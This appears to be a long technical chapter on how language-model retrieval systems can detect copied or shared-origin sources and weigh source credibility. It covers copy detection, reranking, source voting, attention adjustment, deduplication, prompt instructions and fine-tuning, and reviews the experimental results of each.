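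Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying when few wrong answers are possible. With two possible wrong answers instead of 100, the same calculation gives a 67 percent probability of copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method also works poorly when sites copy from a good source, because they share few mistakes. Even ten matching correct answers would raise the probability only to 61 percent. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests that a site may also be copying if it is much more or less accurate on the data it shares with another site than on the rest of its data.

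Six search results rarely contain enough facts for these comparisons. The bookstore analysis considered only pairs of stores with at least ten books in common. The method suits price lists, product specifications and timetables, for which a builder can compare whole websites in advance. But a single detail can reveal a shared origin if it is strange enough. A page that credits Germain with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the nonexistent South Dakota championship almost certainly got that from Germain, directly or through someone else.

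### Credits, owners and registration numbers

Sometimes a site openly shows where its data come from. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues found that 11 of 55 stock-price websites took their data from one company, Financial Content. Some flight-status sites displayed another site's logo, forwarded users' queries to it or embedded its search form. When Li and colleagues kept only one site from each group that shared data, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 86.4 to 92.7 percent for flights. For stock prices it rose only from 90.8 to 92.3 percent, because the copied stock data were more accurate than the copied flight data.

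For news, a program can search for agency credits and datelines, but editors often remove them. Metales and colleagues examined 167 pairs of differently worded articles that a program had matched by date and shared names. Only 9 pairs carried the same agency or press-release credit, while a manual check of 40 pairs found 7 with a common source. Ownership registers can show that two newspapers belong to one group, which makes a shared origin more likely but doesn't prove it, since each may have sent its own reporter.

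Publication times help show which page copied from another, though the earliest page in an archive isn't always the origin. Links can lead to an earlier page, and the builder should check whether that page has a source of its own.

Medical research has the best identifiers for detecting a shared origin. For example, Krishna and colleagues used two papers on the asthma drug dupilumab that have different titles and separate entries in the PubMed database. Both report trial NCT02414854, so they count as one study. A second trial of the drug has its own number, NCT01854047.

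Many papers leave out the trial's registration number. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 750 trials with published results and found the number in 37 percent of the abstracts and 45 percent of the full papers. Links in the other direction were somewhat more common, with 58 percent of the trials' registry entries linking to the article. These links need sorting because many don't lead to the trial's results. *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* collected 1,550 of them from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and 868 led to background reading instead.

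*Linked publications from a single trial* describes a plan for publishers to store the trial number in each article's metadata, so that one query returns every paper on the trial. Where the number is missing, a program can compare the other details that Cochrane's reviewers use.

### What the text can't reveal

Better software can't always detect whether two pages share an origin, because the same text can come from one source or from two. If two newspapers each print "The bridge closed on Monday, a county official said," both reporters may have phoned the same official, or they may have phoned two officials who had each inspected the bridge.

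Liu and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can always recover the origins from the text if two possible situations produce the same text but have different origins. To decide a case like the bridge, the program needs information from outside the articles, such as the reporters' notes or the official's name.

Liu and colleagues also define origins separately for each claim, as the label sheet for the P40 pump does. A detector that groups whole articles can't do this. Suppose a local newspaper reprints an agency's story about a flood and adds its own interview with a farmer about the lost harvest. A detector may correctly put the article in the agency's copy chain, and the two reports do share an origin for the height of the water. But if another newspaper has also interviewed the farmer, the two interviews are separate evidence about the harvest, and a detector that assigned the whole article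 to the agency would discard one of them. The builder should therefore split a page into claims before grouping, at least when only part of its text matches another page.

### Why counting chains isn't enough

A builder might decide to accept a claim once two separate copy chains report it. Suppose someone publishes a false story and ten lightly edited copies, and the detector has a 92 percent chance of linking each copy to the original. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy escapes and looks like a second source is

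1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57

With 20 copies it is 81 percent, so the rule rewards publishing more copies. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, the rule accepted 57 percent of the copied lies. It also rejected half of the true claims, because only one chain had reported them.

Misses tend to cluster because some articles are harder to match than others. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, and the entity-novelty test missed 6 percent of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, the test would have missed at least one rewrite for 46 percent of the articles, but it did so for only 15 percent. When phi4 added invented details, the test missed at least one rewrite for half of the articles.

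The rule almost always fails when two outlets agree on a false story and write it up separately, because there is no copied text to detect. In a test that inserted such claims into real news articles, the rule accepted 99 percent of them.

Dong and colleagues give a source that may be a copy part of a vote, instead of choosing between counting it fully and discarding it. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40 percent chance of being linked, and a copier takes 80 percent of its values. The first source counts as 1. The second counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is the chance that it didn't copy this value from the first. The third could have copied from either, so it counts as 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.46. Together they count as about 2.1 sources instead of 3. However, a copy still gets a full vote if the program assigns it no chance of being linked to another source.

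## Supplying source information when the model answers

A builder who knows who owns a site, or which articles are copies, still has to make the model use that information when it answers. The builder can retrain the model, but it takes less compute to leave the weights alone and change the order of the pages, their number, their arrangement in the prompt or the notes that accompany them. A builder with access to the model's internals can also change how the model processes each page.

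### Background notes on outlets

The most direct option is to put a note about each publisher in the prompt. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes short texts on an outlet's owner, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. If a magazine owned by Tarnbeck reviews the P40 pump, the note would disclose the ownership even if the review does not.

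Schlichtkrull chose 20 questions about controversial subjects and known misinformation. For each, he took two conflicting pages from Google's first page of results. Models gave better answers on controversial topics when they received background notes along with the pages, and people found the notes helpful too. Only 11 researchers took part in the evaluation.

Producing the notes is harder. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 of them from Media Bias/Fact Check and measured how many of their facts a model could reproduce. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7 percent from memory and 26.1 percent with Google search. The automatic grader was noisy, scoring the original notes at only 84.1 percent when it compared them with themselves, but that explains little of GPT-3.5's shortfall.

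Newer models have not done much better. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, gave eight models a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, and none reproduced even 30 percent of the facts. The documents raised GPT-5 mini's score only from 24.8 to 27.8 percent, and it contradicted the original note slightly more often, at 5.5 percent instead of 4.8. For now, builders should prefer human-written notes where they exist. Of the 40 sites in Schlichtkrull's 20 questions, 29 had a report on Media Bias/Fact Check, and 9 of those reports were incomplete. The prompt should therefore distinguish "no note available" from a bad record.

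Like an outlet rating, a note can't reveal that a good newspaper has reprinted a press release.

### Ranking pages by type of source

Search systems commonly score a page by similarity, a number for how closely its meaning matches the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply this by a prior, which is a fixed estimate of how reliable that type of source is:

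score = similarity × prior

The system's priors include 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. It fetches the 15 most similar pages, applies the formula and keeps the best five.

They tried it with ten questions on a collection of 120 health documents, including 10 misleading ones written to match the questions. Precision@5, the share of the five selected pages that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Of the 50 pages selected across all the questions, the number of relevant pages rose from 24 to 36, but the number of misleading ones fell only from 16 to 14, so most of the gain came from replacing off-topic pages. For two questions, the new ranking selected more misleading documents than the old one.

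Even this modest protection depended on favorable conditions. Every document was labeled by type, and all the misleading ones were labeled as AI-generated or user-generated, which had some of the lowest priors. On the web, someone publishing a false health claim can call it a peer-reviewed study. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents were harder to keep out when their labels falsely gave them a type with a higher prior.

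A correct label can also cause the wrong choice. Suppose the retired engineer's blog post about the P40 has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and the newspaper's flood article has 0.6. The blog scores 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 and the newspaper 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the newspaper's passing mention of the pump ranks above the blog post, which has one of the few outside measurements of it.

### Letting sources vote

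Hand-set priors are guesses, so Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability from agreement. Their system, RA-RAG, has a model answer the question separately from each source's documents, and then takes a weighted vote. It learns the weights beforehand from a set of practice questions, without knowing the right answers:

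1. Every source starts with the same weight, and the system takes a vote on each question.
2. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning answers. Questions on which it has nothing relevant don't count.
3. The source's weight becomes N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system votes again and repeats the process until the weights settle.

In one example, two sources wrongly put the return of the television series *Shameless* for season 8 in November 2018, and a third gave the correct month, November 2017. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the first two at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the third at 0.89. With six sources in all, the wrong answer gets a total weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and the right one gets 4.34.

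Asking every source takes many model calls, so the system starts with the most reliable sources and stops once four have given a relevant answer. In a test with 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent. Hwang and colleagues also checked the reliability estimates for real sources. They estimated two politicians' shares of true claims at 0.175 and 0.539, fairly close to the 0.165 and 0.606 based on fact-checkers' verdicts.

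Copies break the method, because its formulas treat all agreement as evidence of reliability. Suppose two careful newspapers are each right on 90 percent of the practice questions, and three websites copy a careless source that is right on 40 percent. The three websites win every vote in the first round, so each gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4. If the newspapers never make the same mistake as the copied source, each matches the winning answer only when both are right:

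0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

That gives each newspaper a weight of 5 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.8. In the next round the copies win by 12 to at most 1.6, and no later round can correct this. The system then consults the three copies first when a user asks a question. A builder using this kind of vote needs to find the copies beforehand, or use a method like that of Dong and colleagues, which estimates copying and accuracy together.

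Some systems instead accept a claim once a fixed number of sources support it. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, shows that this becomes too lenient as the number of sources grows. Suppose a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true before anyone reads the sources, and each source supports it 90 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. A system with a threshold of two accepts the claim whether two of three sources support it or two of six do. But the claim's probability is 39 percent in the first case and about 0.1 percent in the second, because four sources rather than one did not support it.

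That calculation applies only when a source's failure to mention a claim is evidence against it. A flood article that leaves out the P40's power use is no evidence against Tarnbeck's figure. Wu also derives a discount for sources with a shared origin, but the system he measured did not use it.

### Lowering attention to less credible pages

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces a language model's attention weights for documents with low credibility scores. These weights control how much each word in the prompt contributes to the next word of the answer, and the model computes them in many parallel components called attention heads.

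The method first puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Deng and colleagues' method multiplies the attention to each word by the adjusted score of its document, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It does this only in the attention heads with the most influence on the answer. To find them, the researchers took 100 practice questions with one false document each, adjusted one head at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the wrong answer fell. Adjusting every head instead lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on the TriviaQA questions from 64.4 to 51.5 percent.

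The table shows that model's accuracy on TriviaQA. The false documents were news-style articles that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer.

| What the model received | Correct credibility scores | Scores estimated by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four good documents | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Four good documents and a false one, no scores | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| The same five, with scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
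| The same five, after removing those with low scores | Not tested | 57.7% |
| The same five, with attention adjusted | 64.4% | 62.2% |

With correct scores, a builder could remove the false document and get the 64.3 percent in the first row. Adjusting attention is more useful when the scores are imperfect, because removal then throws out good documents too. Putting the scores in the prompt was the least reliable way to use them. It helped Llama 3 but lowered the accuracy of the older Llama 2 13B from 28.0 to 23.1 percent, even with correct scores.

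The scaling formula always gives the lowest-scoring document zero, so if two pages score 9 and 10 out of 10, the adjusted heads give no weight to the page that scored 9. If all the scores are equal, or there is only one page, the formula divides by zero, so it can't help in a case like the hot dog ranking, where the only available page is the bad one. Five copies of a story from a credible agency would also each keep their full weight. And because the method changes the model's internal calculations, a builder can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface.

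### Showing one report per copy chain

Builders can remove copied reports before a model sees them, whereas better credibility scores won't stop the model from counting copies. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated news stream. A small model kept learning from 30 days of reports, and a larger model judged which claims the small model could learn. The stream contained 500 true claims, half of which had only one origin, and 171 lies, each with an original report and ten copies. The judge saw either all the reports received so far, up to ten, or only the earliest from each copy chain. A simulated copy detector had a 92 percent chance of linking a copy to its chain.

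| Judge | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per chain | Lies accepted, all reports | Lies accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 28% | 24% | 56% | 35% |
| phi4 | 51% | 50% | 57% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 84% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 67% | 63% | 47% |

All four judges accepted fewer false claims, but also slightly fewer true ones. Flash improved least because a single report was usually enough for it to accept a claim. With all reports shown, 41 percent of the claims Llama 3.2 accepted were false, compared with 25 percent if it had accepted every claim. Removing copies lowered its figure to 33 percent, which is still worse than accepting everything.

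Metales and colleagues then inserted the claims into real news articles and ran their copy detectors on them, including the test that compares names and numbers.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Lies with reprinted copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies with reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
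| Lies with reworded copies and invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies agreed between two outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The measured improvement for reprints is too high, because the researchers had used the same detector to find those reprints. The reworded copies don't have this problem, and the improvement for them is nearly as large. However, the judge read only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim, so a model that reads whole articles may respond differently.

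Removing copies didn't help against lies coordinated between two outlets. With Llama 3.2 as the judge, it raised the share of lies among accepted claims from 23 to 30 percent. The judge accepted just as many of these lies but fewer true claims, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true ones.

### Grouping records by origin

Keeping only the earliest report also discards whatever the later ones add, such as a local newspaper's interview with a farmer. Liu and colleagues keep that material by combining all the passages from one origin into a single record and deleting only exact repeats. The extra passages had an effect even inside one record. When the researchers gave models 160 words from a document instead of a 40-word part, the probability of the answer the document supported rose by 3 to 30 points, depending on the model and the questions.

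In the main experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that wrongly splitting a group increased its influence and wrongly merging groups reduced it. But four records also have more headings than one record, so in a follow-up they gave both versions the same headings and length. The effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points but still went in the same direction for every model and set of questions.

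A harder test used 48 pairs of invented products. For each product, four differently written texts came from one marketing brief, and four came from separate origins, such as a laboratory and service records. Splitting the marketing texts into four records raised support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral 7B. Wrongly merging the independent texts reduced their influence on three models and slightly increased it on Qwen3-8B.

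The small average for Qwen3-8B combines two large, opposite effects that depended on document order. Merging cut the texts' influence by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 points in the reverse order. Grouping gives each origin one record but doesn't ensure that the model weighs the records equally, so a builder should test the model with the records in several orders.

Someone also has to tell the model which sources share an origin. The number of origins isn't enough, because the same four findings from two laboratories mean something different depending on which laboratory made which finding. Grouping sources wrongly can do as much harm as not grouping them, since treating two separate investigations as one hides the fact that one confirmed the other.

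### Telling the model to count each source once

The easiest option is to add an instruction to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. They tested this on the same cases as before, in which two sources each gave three reports and each report was right 65 percent of the time.

For exact copies, the instruction gives the right answer. It goes wrong when reports from the same source make separate errors, like three unrelated tests by one laboratory. Suppose all six reports agree on a claim that started at even odds. Each report multiplies the odds by 1.857, so the right probability is

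1.857⁶ / (1 + 1.857⁶) ≈ 97.6%

A model that counts each source once would use only two of the reports:

1.857² / (1 + 1.857²) ≈ 77.5%

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases with separate errors. This raised their mean squared error (the average squared distance from the right probability) from almost zero to 0.044.

The instruction's effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 depended on the case, because the model normally gives too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. Its error rose by 0.030 when the reports had separate errors and fell by 0.030 when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases with separate errors, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability, which Luna often repeated anyway. Yet its error fell by 0.014. Ranking the models by how well they followed the rule would have reversed their order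 by how much they benefited.

Part of the damage comes from keeping only each source's earliest report. Taking the majority of its three reports would also count each source once. Shao and colleagues calculate that this would have less than half the error when the reports are independent, because it doesn't discard two reports that contradict a first one that happens to be wrong.

A gentler note said that a copy adds nothing but that different original reports from one source may add something, and it warned against counting either too much or too little. This note was safer, never raising the error by more than 0.0002 across the four models and four levels of dependence. But it helped Haiku much less with copies, lowering the error by 0.003 instead of 0.030. Grouping the reports under source headings, without removing any, made almost no difference on average.

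Shao and colleagues recommend testing each model on questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and adopting the instruction only if it makes the stated probabilities more accurate. Their full set of tests cost between $0.43 and $80.06 per commercial model, so there is little reason to skip this step. Notes about shared sources had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, and for models like these it is better to remove or merge the copies.

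### Choosing among the options

A builder could combine these options, for example by merging pages that share an origin and then adding a note on who owns each publisher. But none of them measures depth, so a passing mention in a credible, independent newspaper would get through all seven.

| Option | What the builder needs to know | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background notes on outlets | Each outlet's owner, funding and record | Research on every outlet, and longer prompts | Copies, reprinted press releases and outlets without notes |
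| Reranking by source type | The true type of every page, and a prior for each type | Very little computing | False labels, copies, and claims for which a low-ranked source is the best one |
| Weighted vote by source | Which pages belong to which source, and practice questions that many sources can answer | A model call for each source consulted | Copies, which gain weight by agreeing, and sudden changes in a source's reliability |
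| Lower attention to weak pages | A credibility score for each page | Access to the model's internals, and a search for the right attention heads in each model | A bad page with no better one beside it, and copies with high scores |
| One report per copy chain | Which reports are copies | Running copy detectors, and losing some true claims | Colluding outlets, undetected rewrites, and new material in later reports |
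| Grouping by origin | The origin of each passage for the claim in question | Tracing origins and merging the text | Mistakes in the grouping, and models that react to the order of the records |
| Instruction to count each source once | Which reports share a source, and whether they are copies | A sentence in the prompt, and a test of each model | The extra evidence in partly independent reports, and models that ignore the instruction |

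## Fine-tuning models to weigh sources

Some models barely change their answers when told in the prompt that several reports share a source. A builder who can change the model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a target, such as a written answer or a probability, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to the target. The model learns whatever helps it match the targets, which may not be what the builder intended.

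### Teaching a model to follow credibility labels

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method called credibility-aware generation. The method labels each document in the prompt as high, medium or low credibility and trains the model to use the labels. Adding labels without this training could lower accuracy. On 2WikiMHQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Llama 2 7B answered 31.2 percent correctly without labels and 17.6 percent with them.

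To build the training data, Pan and colleagues took existing questions and documents, used a search program to score how well each document or sentence matched the question, and converted the scores into the three levels. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labeled documents and the correct answer, and asked for an explanation that took the labels into account, which they used as the training target. Because GPT-3.5 was given the answer, it did not have to work out which document was right.

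The trained Llama 2 7B answered 57.8 percent of the same questions correctly. On news quizzes in which three quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models, Mistral 7B got 31.5 percent right with labels alone and 61.3 percent after training. Part of the gain may come from practice in writing explanations. Pan and colleagues' comparison model, trained without labels, doesn't rule this out because its targets were the original short answers.

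For the tests, they combined three properties into one label, each on a scale from 1 to 3:

credibility = the lower of (relevance, minus a deduction for age) and (source reliability)

A current, highly relevant article from an unreliable site therefore gets a 1. The training labels reflected only relevance, yet the models also followed labels based on age and source, so they had learned to follow the label regardless of what it measured. Pan and colleagues even suggest giving high credibility to documents that match a user's interests, which has nothing to do with whether the documents are right.

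The performance of a model trained this way depends on how accurate its labels are. In the fake-news test, the researchers knew which articles were fake and rated their sources as unreliable. On three other datasets, they replaced the search program's labels with labels that marked exactly which documents supported the answer. This raised the trained 7B Llama's accuracy by an average of 14.4 percentage points, and on one dataset from 34.0 to 62.6 percent. A developer could replace the label "low credibility" with "owned by the manufacturer", but someone would still have to find out who owns the site.

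### Training a model to ignore repetition

Targets can also come from the model itself. Schuster and colleagues used this approach to reduce the effect of repetition, which had reversed their models' preference for government sources. They kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B unchanged as the teacher and trained only a small set of weights added to a second copy, the student.

Each training example consists of two prompts. The first shows two tables that disagree about one fact, each from a different source. The second is identical except that one table appears twice. On both prompts, the student has to match the probabilities that the teacher gives on the first:

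loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's answer 70 percent and the other answer 30 percent. If the student agrees on the first prompt but drops to 35 percent on the second, the loss is

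0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × [0.7 × ln(0.7/0.35) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.65)] ≈ 0.20

If the student drops only to 65 percent, the loss is about 0.005. The first term penalizes changes in the student's answers to ordinary prompts. Schuster and colleagues finished with 200 training steps on that term alone, to preserve more of the original preferences.

The student model was trained on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables about 12 invented subjects, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. It was tested on 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, and the results were averaged over seven training runs.

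| Conflict | Shift caused by repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 percent while the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference. In the second row, the preference for government sources nearly tripled, so the method didn't just preserve the original preference.

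The "after" figures come from the fine-tuned model with a prompt that asks it to consider the credibility of the sources. The original model was tested without this prompt, so the 79.2 percent reflects both the training and the prompt. A builder who uses the training without the prompt shouldn't expect the same result.

The larger problem is that every training pair teaches that an extra table should change nothing. None of them includes a second source that found the fact independently and should make the model more confident. A student model could do well by ignoring all additional tables, but it would then miss real confirmation too. After training, the model's response to two social media users with a table each moved closer to its response to one table with both names above it. This change is right only if one user copied the other, which can't be determined from the prompts. Schuster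 and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would also have worked in their simple setting, but they argue that deletion would be harder on real pages and inappropriate if done without regard to the source.

### Training on copies and new measurements

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing examples. In one prompt, the question is whether a valve is open, and the starting probability is 65 percent. Ava, who was right in 8 of 10 past measurements, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without measuring anything. The prompt states both facts and links Cleo's report to Ava's.

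Bayes' rule supplies the target. Huang and colleagues estimate a source's accuracy by adding one success and one failure to its record, which gives Ava 9/12, or 75 percent. Ava's report is therefore three times as likely if the valve is open as if it is closed:

(0.65 / 0.35) × 3 ≈ 5.57

That is a probability of 84.8 percent. Their formula gives these targets when another report arrives, if Ben was right in 5 of 6 past measurements:

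| Reports that the valve is open | Target |
|---|---|
| Ava's measurement | 84.8% |
| Ava's measurement and Cleo's repetition | 84.8% |
| Two measurements by Ava | 93.3% |
| One measurement each by Ava and Ben | 94.4% |

Ava's second measurement adds a little less information than Ben's, even though Ava and Ben both have an estimated accuracy of 75 percent, because if Ava is less accurate than the record suggests, both of Ava's measurements are less reliable.

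The training combines four penalties. The first is for missing the exact probability on seven of the prompts built around each question. The second is for changing the answer when a copy is added. The third is for changing the log-odds by the wrong amount when a new measurement is added, including after a series of copies. The fourth is for giving a different answer when the same measurements appear in reverse order.

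Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini in this way and compared them with versions trained only on the exact probabilities. Eight repetitions of one report moved the log-odds of the comparison version of Qwen by an average of 1.01, enough to change a probability from 50 to 73 percent. With all four penalties, the log-odds moved by 0.09, enough to change it from 50 to 52 percent. The results for Phi were similar.

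The comparison is somewhat unfair because none of the seven prompts used for the simpler training contains a copy. Every added report in them is a new measurement, so the model unsurprisingly learned to count every report. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods used different prompts, but they didn't test the obvious alternative of adding copies, with the correct probabilities, to the simpler method's training prompts.

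More convincing evidence comes from pairs of prompts with the same author and reported outcome, which differed only in whether the author had made a new measurement or repeated an old one. On a scale where 0 is no difference in response and 1 is the correct difference, Qwen rose from 0.03 to 0.78 and Phi from 0.07 to 0.77. Their accuracy on new measurements stayed about the same, so they had not simply learned to ignore later reports.

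In a single run with Qwen, Huang and colleagues also tried a version of their method without the penalties for order and for new measurements after copies. It resisted eight repetitions about as well as the full method, but its typical error in responding to new evidence was 0.59 in log-odds, compared with 0.41. Training the model to ignore copies therefore solved only part of the problem, even though the training examples included some new measurements.

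The gains shrank when the starting probabilities and accuracy records differed from those in training. Qwen's error on new evidence then fell only from 0.98 to 0.87. The prompts are also much clearer than web pages, since they explicitly identify who made a measurement and who repeated it. Huang and colleagues assume that this information is always correct. If a copy detector wrongly marks an investigation as a reprint, a model that has learned to discount reprints will discard it.

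Each report in these prompts is also either a pure copy or includes its own measurement, so none resembles the reporters who phone one witness on a bad line. Shao and colleagues calculated exact probabilities for such cases and used them only to test models, but the probabilities could also serve as training targets.

### Why the target should not be the truth

Builders often know whether a training claim is true, but the probability that the evidence justifies is a better training target than the true answer, because good evidence sometimes supports a false claim. If two independent laboratories happen to make the same error, a model trained to reject their conclusion learns to distrust independent laboratories, or to guess from some irrelevant detail.

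Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of target on a task unrelated to sources. Over five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. It must work out whether this user cares about price, duration, departure time or the number of stops. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, report that untrained models often fall back on rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

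In one set of training examples, the recommended flight was always the one the user wanted. In the other, it was the best guess of a program that applied Bayes' rule to the user's earlier choices, and this guess was often wrong in the first rounds. The table shows how often each model picked the right flight after five rounds.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Trained on correct answers | Trained on best guesses |
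|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The program itself reached 81 percent. Imitating its guesses, including the wrong ones, worked better than imitating perfect answers, probably because the model could learn the guesses from the information it had. In the first round, nothing in the prompt shows what the user wants, so a correct recommendation can only teach the model to be confident without a reason. The models trained on guesses also did better at recommending hotels and choosing products from a shopping site, tasks they had not trained on.

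Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activity of the two trained versions of Gemma. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from both models' middle layers, more accurately in the model trained on guesses. Transplanting that model's estimates into the other one improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the model trained on guesses. Training on guesses had therefore improved both the estimates and the way the model used them. Poor estimates and poor use of them are the two faults that Ashkinaze and colleagues separated in models that weigh news sites, so it is encouraging that one method can reduce both.

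However, nobody has shown that training a model on the flight task improves its judgment about sources. Qiu and colleagues could calculate perfect guesses because they had only 624 possible users. For most questions on the web, developers would have to estimate how often a company exaggerates or a newspaper copies, and the model would learn any errors in those estimates.

### Learning whom to trust from a track record

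Models can also learn to judge a source by its past answers. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this with other language models as the sources. The model being trained sees these peers' answers to five earlier questions, then their answers to a new one. Training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers instead of giving it answers to imitate.

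In the first experiment, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B, rewarded only for correct final answers, reached 86.5 percent accuracy on mathematics problems when it could read both peers' reasoning. Zhou and colleagues then made the reliable peer wrong and the unreliable one right on the final question. Accuracy dropped only to 81.1 percent, so the model had mostly picked the answer that looked more plausible, regardless of the peers' earlier records. When both peers were wrong, accuracy dropped to 48.7 percent.

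Their solution, Epistemic Context Learning, prevents this shortcut by splitting the task in two. The model first sees only the earlier questions and answers, and describes how reliable each peer is. It then receives the new question with this description instead of the earlier questions and answers. Rewarding the model for naming the most reliable peer in the first step raised its accuracy on the mathematics problems to 100 percent. The same reward without the split lowered accuracy from 86.5 to 75.7 percent, because the model used clues in the current answers to earn the reward without studying the earlier ones.

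A harder test used four peers, three of which gave subtly wrong answers with convincing explanations. The method raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 78.9 to 90.0 percent on 90 general knowledge questions, and from 62.5 to 70.0 percent on 40 science questions, a gain of only three questions. In both tests one peer was always right, and no newspaper is that reliable.

A model that relies on sources' records can also be badly misled by a source with a good one. With the two-step method, switching the peers' roles lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40 percent, which shows that it was using the record. A website that copies a careful newspaper for a year will build up the newspaper's record without doing any reporting of its own.

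A source's accuracy on one kind of claim may not predict its accuracy on another. In the experiment with two villagers who forecast river levels, Guan also asked models about the causes of local events. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit for natural explanations, but almost no extra credit for explanations that involved spirits. These models had no special training, and some caution of this kind is sensible. Developers who train a model on track records should check that it doesn't trust a good sports reporter as much on medicine as on sports.

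### Four examples for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on the claim that Tarnbeck's P40 pump uses at least 15 percent less electricity than comparable pumps. Before any evidence, the claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and a careful test gives the correct result 80 percent of the time. Tarnbeck would put the claim on its website 90 percent of the time if it is true and 60 percent of the time if it is false. These figures are invented, but a real training set would need similar estimates.

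| Example | Pages in the prompt | Target probability | Target answer | Shortcut the model could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pair | Two laboratories each bought a P40 and confirmed the claim | 94% | Two laboratories found this separately. | Two publishers mean two sources. |
| Copied pair | One laboratory's test, and a magazine article about that test | 80% | One laboratory found this. | Similar wording means a copy. |
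| Self-published page | Tarnbeck's product page | 60% | Tarnbeck reports this, without an outside test. | Company pages are unreliable. |
| Passing mention | A newspaper article saying that fire crews used the P40 in a flood | 50% | The article doesn't cover electricity use. | Short mentions are useless. |

The first two targets come from multiplying the odds by 4 for each separate test. Tarnbeck's page multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, and the flood article leaves them unchanged.

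To block the shortcuts, the builder has to add examples in which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Some copied articles should have completely new wording and extra names, while some reports from independent laboratories should share phrases because the laboratories filled in the same standard form. The publishers, length and order of the pages should match across the two pairs, so that only the account of who measured the pump differs. The wording of that account should also vary, or the model may learn that "according to" always marks a copy.

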